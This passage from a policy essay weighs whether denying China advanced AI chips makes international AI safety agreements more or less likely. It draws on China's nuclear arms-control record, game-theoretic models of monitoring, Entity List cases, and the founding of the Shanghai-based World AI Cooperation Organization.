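A weak state might sign an agreement to slow the leader and then keep developing AI in secret. McGuire raises this objection himself and answers that China would fear being caught cheating by a far more advanced United States.

The incentive to cheat depends on the kind of limit. Under a ceiling of 100 units, a state with 40 can expand openly until it reaches 100, so at first only the leader has a reason to cheat. Under a freeze, the lagging state breaks the rules as soon as it adds a chip. A leader that worries about Chinese cheating therefore has some reason to offer a ceiling, although it would prefer a freeze in every other respect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance checks into AI chips, compares types of agreement by how much the first defector would improve its chance of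 winning the race. It judges that this gain would be smallest under agreements with good verification, because a defector would find it hard to build a large lead.

Stafford and Trager tested a version of their model in which the lagging state can do research in secret. In some cases the lagging state gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, offers no bargain. In others, such as when the breakthrough is many years off or accidents would do great damage, the lagging state is better off accepting the leader's technology than spending resources to duplicate it. The leader then needs no inspectors, but the technology it shares must be worth having.

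Gan's model is the best support for denial on this point. He calculates how long each country has to respond when it discovers that the other has been advancing in secret. The more time it has, the less monitoring it needs to deter cheating. A follower with as much compute as the leader would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring as one with less. Denial could therefore make an agreement easier to enforce by keeping China short of chips, whether or not it makes China more willing to accept one.

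But Gan's results are very sensitive to the cost of monitoring. In his example, a pause can last through month 18.9. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could reach the frozen frontier in less and less time, and after that month monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it makes a pause impossible from the start. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm a state suffers when inspectors learn its secrets. That harm could be large for China, because inspections could expose breaches of the chip controls.

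## How China treated arms control while it was behind

China's nuclear history shows how one lagging state behaved, which can be compared with what the race models assume such states want. China exploded its first atomic bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the United States, and has had far fewer warheads than either superpower ever since. It denounced one nuclear test ban and signed another, and it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. If lagging states favour limits, China should have asked for them for most of this time. It did, but the limits it asked for were very different from those it accepted.

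### The Soviet reply to the Baruch Plan

The Soviet Union was the first state to decide whether to accept nuclear arms control while it was behind. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations for the international control of atomic energy. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), an international authority would have run all the dangerous work, and no state could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would have given up its bombs in stages, after a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Moscow would have revealed its secrets at the start, when Washington had given up very little and could still pull out.

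The Baruch Plan would eventually have left no state with atomic bombs, but until then the United States would have remained the only one that had them. Stalin was close to having his own bomb and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank, would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, all of which were American, within three months. Only then would they consider how to make sure that everyone complied, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an American government history.

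Stalin started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and did not stop it for the Baruch Plan talks. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses cables from Stalin's papers to show how carefully Moscow managed its position. When the Americans complained that Soviet proposals did not mention inspection, Stalin approved a new point calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its atomic monopoly, which required a coherent alternative whether or not an agreement was possible. An observer who judged Moscow's willingness to cooperate by its proposals would have rated it much too high.

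The episode is weaker evidence about lagging states than it seems, because the United States, which was ahead, was also negotiating only for propaganda by mid-1946, as Zaidi and Dafoe find. They think the talks would have failed for several independent reasons.

### The test ban of 1963

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could go on testing underground. China carried out its first nuclear test fifteen months later.

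Beijing responded within a week with a proposal, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. It called on all countries to renounce nuclear weapons and destroy their stockpiles. As first steps, they would close their military bases abroad, stop trading in nuclear weapons and know-how, end all tests, including underground ones, and set up nuclear-free zones, one of which would cover the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Premier Zhou Enlai then wrote to the world's heads of government to ask for a conference.

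Signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would have kept China behind the three powers that negotiated it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already tested weapons and could keep improving them underground, while a newcomer that signed would have had to carry out even its first tests there. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), published on the day of China's first test, called the treaty "a big fraud" that aimed to consolidate the three powers' monopoly.

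China's own proposal resembled Gromyko's. China would have given up a bomb it was about to have, and the superpowers would have given up thousands they already had. Neither superpower was likely to agree, so Beijing risked little by proposing it. The offer may still have been sincere, since a country without nuclear weapons would be safer if nobody had them. But China would also have had good reason to propose total disarmament if it only wanted to discredit a treaty it had no intention of signing.

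An American offer came closer to testing Beijing's sincerity. On the day of its first nuclear test, China had pledged never to use nuclear weapons first and had urged the other nuclear states to agree not to use them either. *Limited Test Ban*, a June 1966 report by the New Zealand Press Association, says that the American ambassador asked whether China would consider a mutual promise of no first use in connection with the test ban. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party newspaper, called this a fraud to induce China to join and said that China would not take part in the test ban under any circumstances. Washington may not have meant the offer seriously, and the report gives only the Chinese version of it. Still, China refused to explore a deal that could have limited the United States in a way similar to what China had asked for, in exchange for limits on its own testing. China tested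 its first full-scale hydrogen bomb a year later.

In 1963 China was behind, but it also had a grievance. By its account, the Soviet Union had agreed to help it develop nuclear weapons and then tore up the agreement in 1959. Its former supplier was now signing a treaty with the Americans that would have made China's own programme harder. The episode therefore cannot show how much of China's refusal came from being behind and how much from the broken promise.

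### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was meant to freeze the number of nuclear powers at five. It lets states that had tested a device before 1967 keep their weapons, though they promise to pursue disarmament, and bans other members from acquiring them. China qualified as one of the five because it had tested a device in 1964.

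China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. It agreed not to help other countries build nuclear weapons, but the treaty put no limit on the size of its own arsenal. In return, the treaty recognised China as a legitimate nuclear power and obliged most other countries, including its neighbours Japan and South Korea, not to acquire nuclear weapons. Outside pressure also mattered, since the United States was using sanctions over missile sales in those years to change China's export behaviour.

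In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast interview *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, the host, Sebastian Mallaby, suggested that Washington and Beijing could agree to restrict powerful AI models that anyone can download, and supply AI to other countries on condition that they did the same. He modelled the idea on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and McGuire replied that China did not join that treaty until 1992. This long delay is weak evidence that being behind makes a state refuse arms control. France, which also developed nuclear weapons late, joined in the same year, and a state that had already tested had little to lose under the treaty's rules.

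Mallaby's comparison fits better than McGuire acknowledges, because Mallaby's bargain would also make China one of the states that set the rules. The precedent suggests that Beijing might accept limits on who else gets a dangerous technology much sooner than limits on its own work. It is weak evidence of whether Beijing would agree to restrict its own work.

### The test ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear test explosions, including underground ones. China signed it while still far behind, even though it limited China's own work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the United States had carried out 1,030 tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China 45. A ban on further tests froze that gap in experience.

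American supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty thought it would preserve the US lead over China. A commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) argued that the treaty would limit the ability of states such as China to test sophisticated new warhead designs, while the United States, after more than a thousand tests, had no military or technical reason to resume testing. By signing the treaty, China appeared to have agreed to stay behind.

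In 1993 China promised to help conclude a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, and the talks began in Geneva in January 1994. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*, records that China carried out one or two tests a year during the talks. The mediators wanted to finish by spring 1995. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, says that China and France prevented this for domestic reasons, in China's case because it wanted to continue testing. China held its last test on 29 July 1996, announced the same day that it would stop, and signed the treaty in September.

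China used that time to develop smaller warheads. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) explains that a lighter warhead lets a missile fly further, and that several small ones can fit on one missile. In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025), the physicist Hui Zhang uses new Chinese sources to examine the purpose of each test, and concludes that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some had thought. By 1996 China had conducted almost a thousand fewer tests than the United States, but its best warheads were not far behind. Using Zhang's figures, the National Institute for Public Policy reports that one Chinese design is about 90% as efficient as the American W76 warhead and another about 80% as efficient as the W88, the most sophisticated strategic warhead in the American arsenal.

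China kept testing nuclear weapons until it had the designs it wanted and only then let the limit on testing take effect, so the limit did less to hold it at an inferior level. In the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), the government said it had already built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force".

Senior Colonel Zou Yunhua, who served on the Chinese delegation, gave other reasons in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998), written for CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. According to CISAC's summary, Beijing wanted to move with the world trend towards cooperation, and it needed a peaceful environment because economic development came before military spending. As a participant, Zou had reason to present her government's motives favourably, but these motives are compatible with the technical one. A government that had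 the warheads it needed could stop testing without giving up much, and improve its reputation by doing so.

China also bargained hard over the terms of the test ban treaty. It wanted the treaty to include a promise of no first use and assurances for states without nuclear weapons. It resisted on-site inspection procedures that it thought other states could abuse. It insisted that the treaty take full legal force only after every state able to test had joined, including India, which has never signed. By 2016, 36 of the 44 states whose ratification the treaty requires had ratified it, but China had not. Until all 44 do, no member can demand an on-site inspection, so China gave up testing without having to admit inspectors.

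China seems to have kept its promise not to test. Johnson wrote in 2013 that no signatory had conducted a nuclear test explosion since signing. In 2019 a senior American intelligence official implied that China might not be complying, citing its lack of transparency, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*. Secrecy is much weaker evidence than a detected explosion, but because China has avoided inspections, it has no agreed way to clear itself.

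### Asking the leaders to cut first

Beijing's 1996 statement also called on states with "huge nuclear arsenals" to keep reducing them drastically. China still holds that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate over its own weapons. This suits a lagging state even better than a ceiling, because China remains free to expand its arsenal while the leading states shrink theirs.

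China's nuclear arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2019 to about 600 in 2025 and is expected to exceed 1,000 by 2030, according to American government assessments cited in China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026). The build-up began while the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads each, so Beijing can say that it is only narrowing a gap. But it has not offered to stop at any particular number, and it suspended nuclear talks with Washington in 2024.

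Many American officials conclude that China is not interested in limits on itself. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, quotes two of them. Elbridge Colby, who served in the first Trump administration, called the Chinese "uninterested" in the kind of measures Washington and Moscow had developed to reduce nuclear risks. Frank Klotz, an Obama official, similarly said China had little interest in formal talks on reducing its weapons.

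McGuire attributes this to doctrine, particularly the belief that arms control weakened the Soviet Union. He told Mallaby that the Chinese also see arms control as a way for Americans to keep other countries down. He names no Chinese text in the interview, and his evidence is partly what he learned as an official, which outsiders cannot check. The idea that great powers use treaties to protect their advantages does appear in China's public documents, most clearly in its 1964 attack on the test ban. The claim about the Soviet Union is more discouraging. In 1964 Beijing objected to a treaty that three other states had written for their own benefit. Better terms could answer that objection, but they would not help much if China's strategists believe that Moscow lost by negotiating at all.

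China has accepted many limits on its weapons. According to the encyclopedia entry *China and weapons of mass destruction*, it joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The chemical treaty bans a whole class of weapons for every member, and international inspectors check factories. It gives no group of countries special privileges and does not preserve any leader's advantage, which may be why Beijing accepted inspections there after resisting them in the test ban talks.

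China also kept its nuclear arsenal small for decades without a treaty requiring it to. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, a 1996 journal article, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston judged that China already had the technical capacity to make its nuclear forces two to three times larger. China did not do so until after 2019. Its promise of no first use, in force since 1964, is harder to assess as evidence of restraint. A state with 200 warheads would be destroyed if it fired first at a state with thousands, so the promise ruled out something China had little reason to do. The promise will become better evidence as the arsenal grows, because China will give up more by keeping it.

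In the National Institute paper *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign AI rules and break them while Americans obey. Their evidence about China is its conduct under trade agreements, and their examples of cheating on arms control are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. China's nuclear record supports a different worry, that Beijing will spend years avoiding a limit that hurts it and then comply with the one it finally signs.

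### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Moscow and Beijing both rejected limits while they were still working towards a bomb, as McGuire would expect of a state that thinks it can succeed. But McGuire's plan also requires the lagging state to lose hope and ask for terms, and neither country accepted a limit for that reason. China's largest concession, ending its nuclear tests, came after it had succeeded. On this evidence, a China kept short of chips would be more likely to postpone an agreement than to hurry into one.

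This history is a limited guide to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are a single case, and they list many ways in which AI differs. One is that nuclear tests can be detected from outside. Seismometers in other countries record underground explosions, so China could make a believable promise to stop testing while keeping inspectors out. Training an AI model gives no such signal. Large data centres are hard to hide, but it is easy to hide what runs inside them, and Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. An AI agreement would need intrusive checks from the start, of the kind China resisted in the 1990s.

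AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The test ban talks lasted 32 months. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, a model that took 100 units of compute to train when such talks opened would take about six when they closed. Negotiators would have to keep revising any limit on compute, and a lagging state that stalled for two years, as China did, could develop several generations of models. China's delay in the nuclear talks let it finish a set of warhead designs. A similar delay in AI talks might let it catch up entirely, or leave it much further behind if the leader used the two years better.

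Ownership also matters. In 1996 the Chinese government could end nuclear testing by giving an order to its own weapons laboratories. Private companies build most AI, and their models earn money across the economy. Beijing probably has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, so it could still order them to stop. But China said it signed the test ban to concentrate on economic growth, and ending nuclear tests did not slow that growth. A government with the same priority could lose much more by limiting AI, because the limit could slow growth.

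The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is probably whether a country can have enough. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point of this kind. China could stop testing after 45 explosions, compared with America's 1,030, because it did not need to match the leader. But its recent nuclear build-up shows that a government can change its mind about how much is enough. Chinese leaders have no natural place to stop if they think every improvement in AI adds to a country's power, but if Chan is right that they mainly want a tool for industry and services, they may be able to stop short of the most capable systems.

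## Whether denial removes China's stake and leads it to build its own institutions

When the Soviet Union broke off its nuclear help to China in 1959, it also gave up a way of influencing Beijing. China could not lose Soviet help by denouncing the 1963 test ban, because the help had already stopped. Some critics of the chip controls think Washington has made a similar mistake with AI by reducing China's stake in shared arrangements, meaning what it would lose without them. Their argument has four premises:

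1. States keep to shared rules partly because they would lose something by leaving.
2. Access to the leader's technology is a large part of what China would lose by staying outside arrangements that the United States leads.
3. Denial takes that access away and leads Beijing to expect that it will not return.
4. A state with little to lose in shared bodies puts its effort into bodies it controls, and these replace the shared ones.

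The International Space Station is good evidence that a stake in a joint project can keep rivals cooperating. Russian engines keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply much of the power for the Russian section. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the two governments cut many of their other ties. The head of Russia's space agency said that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but Russia later agreed to stay until 2028. Neither side could easily run the station alone or had a replacement ready.

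It is harder to show that American chips gave China this kind of stake in AI safety, or that losing them is why China has built its own institutions.

### Trade-expectations theory

Dale Copeland's trade-expectations theory is the best-known account of how the fear of losing trade changes a state's behaviour. Copeland, an American political scientist, set it out in a 1996 article and extended it in a 2015 book, *Economic Interdependence and War*. Liberal scholars had long argued that trading partners avoid war because war would end the trade. Realists replied that dependence makes a state vulnerable, which gives it a reason to seize what it needs before someone cuts it off. Copeland thought each side was right under different conditions, because a dependent state stays peaceful while its leaders expect trade to continue and becomes more dangerous when they expect it to stop.

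As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose trade is worth 60 to a state while it lasts, and losing it would leave the state 40 worse off because its factories have come to rely on imports. If its leaders think trade is 90% likely to continue, they value the relationship at 50 (54 minus 4). If they think it is only 20% likely to continue, they value it at minus 20 (12 minus 32). The difference comes entirely from their expectations, and the state may be importing the same amount in both cases.

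Copeland's leading case is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and American officials applied the freeze so strictly that oil shipments stopped. Japan had at most two years of oil in stock, and its planners believed that every month of waiting left them weaker. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

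Critics object that the embargo was a response to the war of conquest Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. Japan's aggression had therefore caused the poor trade prospects that Copeland treats as a cause of aggression. He replies that Japanese leaders had feared losing access to markets and raw materials since the early 1930s, when the large economies raised tariffs and formed trading blocs.

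The same objection applies to chips. American officials justify the controls partly by citing the Chinese military's use of AI, so rivalry between the two countries could have caused both the controls and any Chinese reluctance to cooperate.

Copeland's theory is about war, a much bigger step than declining to join an AI safety agreement, but it suggests that the effect of denial depends on what Beijing expects to be able to buy in future as well as on what it can buy now. This may help explain why China has blocked imports of the H200 chip, which Washington is willing to sell. A government that expects the seller to change its mind has a reason to avoid depending on the product. Each chip China declines to buy also reduces what Washington could threaten to take away in a later dispute. But Beijing also wants to create a market for its own chipmakers, which would lead to the same policy.

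### What China had to lose

No AI safety arrangement has offered access to chips as a benefit of membership. Before October 2022, Chinese firms bought Nvidia's best chips without their government joining any such arrangement, and since then joining one would not have restored their access. The controls therefore removed access that Washington might have turned into a stake in AI safety cooperation, rather than a stake that already existed.

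Some treaties make access a benefit of membership. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade in certain dangerous chemicals with states outside it, so a country with a chemical industry loses trade by staying out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises its members help with civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could give members access to chips that non-members cannot buy. Such an agreement would require some denial, because countries would not join to get chips they could already buy.

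China takes part in international AI forums to influence the rules under which its firms sell models abroad, to let its scientists meet foreign colleagues, and to look responsible. Chip controls leave most of these benefits intact, which weakens the claim that access to technology makes up a large part of China's stake.

### Two safety partners on the Entity List

The Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, is more directly relevant to these benefits. Since 2025 it has included two Chinese organisations that had taken part in international work on AI safety.

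Zhipu, the laboratory that now calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List, saying its research helped to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

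The other is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. In March 2024 it co-hosted a meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A year later the Commerce Department listed the academy among organisations that the department accused of developing advanced AI, supercomputers or AI chips for users with close ties to China's military industry. The academy protested and asked to be removed from the list.

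The listings matter to the argument about stakes because safety work protected neither organisation. A Chinese laboratory deciding whether to sign an international pledge could see that signing had not helped Zhipu. US officials can reply that a voluntary safety pledge should not exempt a company from controls on military technology, and that nobody had promised it would. But even if the United States had good reasons for each listing, Chinese laboratories may have concluded that safety cooperation does not improve how it treats them.

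There is little sign that the listings changed how either organisation behaved. In 2025 METR, an American research group, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies. Zhipu was not among them, but MiniMax, a Chinese signatory not on the Entity List, and several signatories from other countries were also missing, so the listing cannot easily explain Zhipu's failure to publish. The Beijing Academy continued to invite foreign scientists to its annual conference.

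The listings create practical obstacles. The export rules do not cover published research or forbid conversation, so an American scientist may still discuss safety with Zhipu. But sending it unpublished software for testing models could require a licence, and a cautious university or company may avoid any contact. Cooperation could then shrink because Americans withdraw, even if the Chinese side remains willing.

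### The space station and the supercomputers

In April 2011 the US Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which barred NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China without specific authorisation. China launched the first module of its own space station, Tiangong, in 2021 and finished the station in 2022.

China's leadership approved its human spaceflight programme in 1992, with a space station as the last of three stages, so the 2011 law could not have caused the plan to build one. China might have built a smaller station, or taken longer over it, if it had been able to join the international one. In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said that his country hoped to become a partner, but exclusion closed off that option.

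The two countries also continued to cooperate a little on space safety. The Wolf Amendment lets NASA work with China if officials certify that the work will not transfer sensitive technology. In 2021, when both countries had spacecraft around Mars, NASA exchanged orbital data with the Chinese space agency to reduce the risk of a collision. In 2025 a NASA official said that the Chinese agency had warned NASA of a possible collision between satellites and had offered to move its own. By then the amendment had blocked ordinary cooperation for fourteen years. Avoiding a collision served both sides and required them to reveal little, so it was easier to cooperate on than most AI safety measures would be.

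China also opened its Tiangong space station to foreign experiments. It invited proposals through the United Nations and in 2019 accepted nine projects involving institutions from seventeen countries. Two European astronauts trained with Chinese crews in 2017, though the European Space Agency later said it had no plans to send anyone to the station.

Supercomputing gives clearer evidence that denial made China less open. In 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. A year later Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine with Chinese processors, took first place on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest computers that relies on voluntary submissions. The United States added more Chinese supercomputing bodies to the Entity List in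 2019 and 2021.

By 2021 foreign experts believed that China had two machines able to perform a billion billion calculations a second, which would have put them at the top of the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. China submitted neither to the list. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, suggested that the Chinese wanted to avoid attention that might bring more restrictions. The number of Chinese machines on the list fell from more than 200 in 2019 to about 50 by mid-2025.

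This pattern fits denial better than it fits ambition. A government that wanted prestige would have reported the fastest computers in the world, as China did in 2016. The timing suggests that repeated denial mattered, because China kept submitting its best machines after the first listings and stopped only after later ones. China did not keep the machines entirely secret. In 2021 a Chinese team won a leading supercomputing prize for a simulation it had run on one of the unreported machines, and published the results, while the computing centre withheld the machine's score on the standard speed test.

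The supercomputers are thus a precedent for the worry that Chinese AI laboratories under the chip controls will keep quiet about their compute.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main new institution for AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. It grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and the conference published Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) the same day. In June 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join, as G7 leaders ended a summit at which they had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models, according to Stan (2026),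 in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*.

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian states among them. Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela also signed. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and membership soon reached 38. No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined. China became the first country to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, and Russia's government accepted it later that month.

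The organisation has a Council and a Secretariat. India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, lists its tasks as building members' AI capacity, setting technical standards, making systems work together, supporting open-source AI and coordinating with the United Nations. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of the agreement, adds joint research and education projects, help aligning national strategies, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. Xi has also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

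WAICO's role in safety is still limited. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement aims to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", and Xi called at the launch for keeping AI under human control. None of the tasks in these accounts involves testing models, collecting accident reports, restricting what members may build or inspecting their laboratories. Common technical standards could later include safety standards, and China's 2025 action plan proposed that countries assess risks and share information about threats. So far, WAICO's members have made a pledge, the second rung of the ladder, and have a forum where they could go further.

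Its membership also limits what it could do about the most dangerous systems. The United States and Britain are not members, and almost no member other than China trains frontier models. It could spread safe practices among governments that use AI, but Beijing is unlikely to propose a limit on frontier training that applies only to members, because that would bind Chinese laboratories but not American ones.

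### The reasons Beijing gives

WAICO's founding documents do not say that denial led China to create it, though Chinese officials might be expected to say so if it had. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), by which China's legislature ratified the agreement, is one sentence long and gives no reasons. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman explained the ratification in terms of practical cooperation with the Global South and letting all countries share in the benefits of AI. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called the organisation a response to developing countries that wanted to close the digital divide. A commentary in a state newspaper, Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), pointed to slow and fragmented governance in which developing countries have too little say.

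Chinese leaders come closer to the subject in their speeches. When Li proposed the organisation in 2025, he warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. He also named a shortage of AI chips and barriers to the movement of talent as obstacles to progress. In his speech the day after the signing, Xi objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, plausibly interprets the remark as a rebuttal of American policy. *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026), a report in the Italian newspaper La Verità, says Xi openly criticised American limits on chip exports, but the words it quotes, about AI not being a solo effort by one country, do not mention chips.

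The clearest official link between technology denial and WAICO dates from 2023, when the Chinese government issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, from which WAICO descends. The initiative opposed disrupting AI supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The United States had tightened its chip rules only the day before, too late to have prompted the document, but its 2022 rules were already a year old. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's paper that explicitly contrasts WAICO's open approach with an American one built on export controls.

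Official silence is weak evidence that denial was not a cause, because China was recruiting countries that also want American chips and investment, and a charter that attacked Washington would have made joining more awkward for them. The speeches are also weak evidence that denial was a cause, since a government that wanted to lead a new organisation for other reasons would still find the chip controls a useful example of why the world needed one.

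### China's earlier institutions

China was building its own institutions well before the October 2022 controls. Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, amid complaints that the United States and its allies had too many votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, France and Germany, which joined despite American objections. China holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions. China also remains a member of the World Bank, which has financed many projects jointly with the new bank.

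Governments agreed in 2010 to meet the complaint by giving China a larger share of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. The Chinese-led bank still opened a month later. By then China had found members, staff and money for it, and had no reason to abandon it.

China has hosted the World Internet Conference every year since 2014 and turned it into an international organisation in July 2022, three months before the main US chip controls. Some denial preceded that change, because Washington had put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but the conference itself is older than the listing. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, connects WAICO with the Chinese government's 2017 AI development plan, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation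 by 2030.

Beijing also favours United Nations processes run by governments over those in which companies and campaigners take part, according to CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia. It wants each state to decide for itself how to use and regulate technology, and in July 2026 Chinese diplomats presented a paper on "digital sovereignty" to a United Nations meeting. Beijing would hold this view whether or not it could buy Nvidia's chips, since it suits a government that controls information at home.

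Chatham House adds that China's bid to lead would carry little weight without impressive models of its own. The timing of the launch supports this, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute, describes the release and the conference as parts of one strategy to offer developing countries open models, low prices and infrastructure. On these accounts, China built WAICO because it had something to offer other countries, which is nearly the opposite of the view that it did so because U.S. denial had removed its stake in cooperating.

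American withdrawal from international AI efforts, rather than technology denial, may have contributed to China building its own institutions. *Two Symphonies, One World*, an essay on WAICO, describes the organization as filling a vacuum that Washington left. When American officials decline to join or lead these efforts, China can lead more easily, whatever chips it has.

### How denial could affect other countries

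Denial may also have helped WAICO by driving other states towards it. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips freely, a large middle group faced caps, and China and a few others could buy none. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the middle group would resent depending on American goodwill. It predicted that some would drift towards China and others would build separate AI tools from open-source models, of which China is a leading supplier.

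Countries from the middle group, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya, have joined WAICO, which is consistent with that forecast but is weak evidence for it. The rule put every country except eighteen allies in the lower groups, so any organisation without Western members would have drawn its members from them. The Trump administration also withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, and WAICO gained its members more than a year later. A better test would be whether countries that faced American limits on chips joined sooner than similar countries that did not.

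### Whether a separate body adds or replaces

WAICO would reduce AI safety cooperation if Beijing used it as a reason to leave shared forums or ignore their rules. It would increase cooperation if it brought in countries that had no other forum, or developed positions that China then took to talks with the West.

China has its own separate bodies but still takes part in some Western-led forums. It signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. It did not sign the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit six months later, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' commitments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement, while the United States and Britain declined. On military AI, it endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023 but not the more detailed document from a follow-up meeting in Seoul in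 2024. The chip controls were in force throughout, so they alone cannot explain why China endorsed some statements and not others. The wording and the hosts may matter more.

At the UN General Assembly in 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States then co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution was binding, but Beijing would have had little reason to support the American text if denial had removed all of China's stake in shared forums.

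China has sometimes built its own institutions because others left it out. In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of government AI safety institutes without China. Three months later, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents them abroad as a counterpart to those institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes this as a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. The association can make cooperation easier, because foreign safety officials now have an organization to contact. However, one of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, so any joint technical work has to take export restrictions into account.

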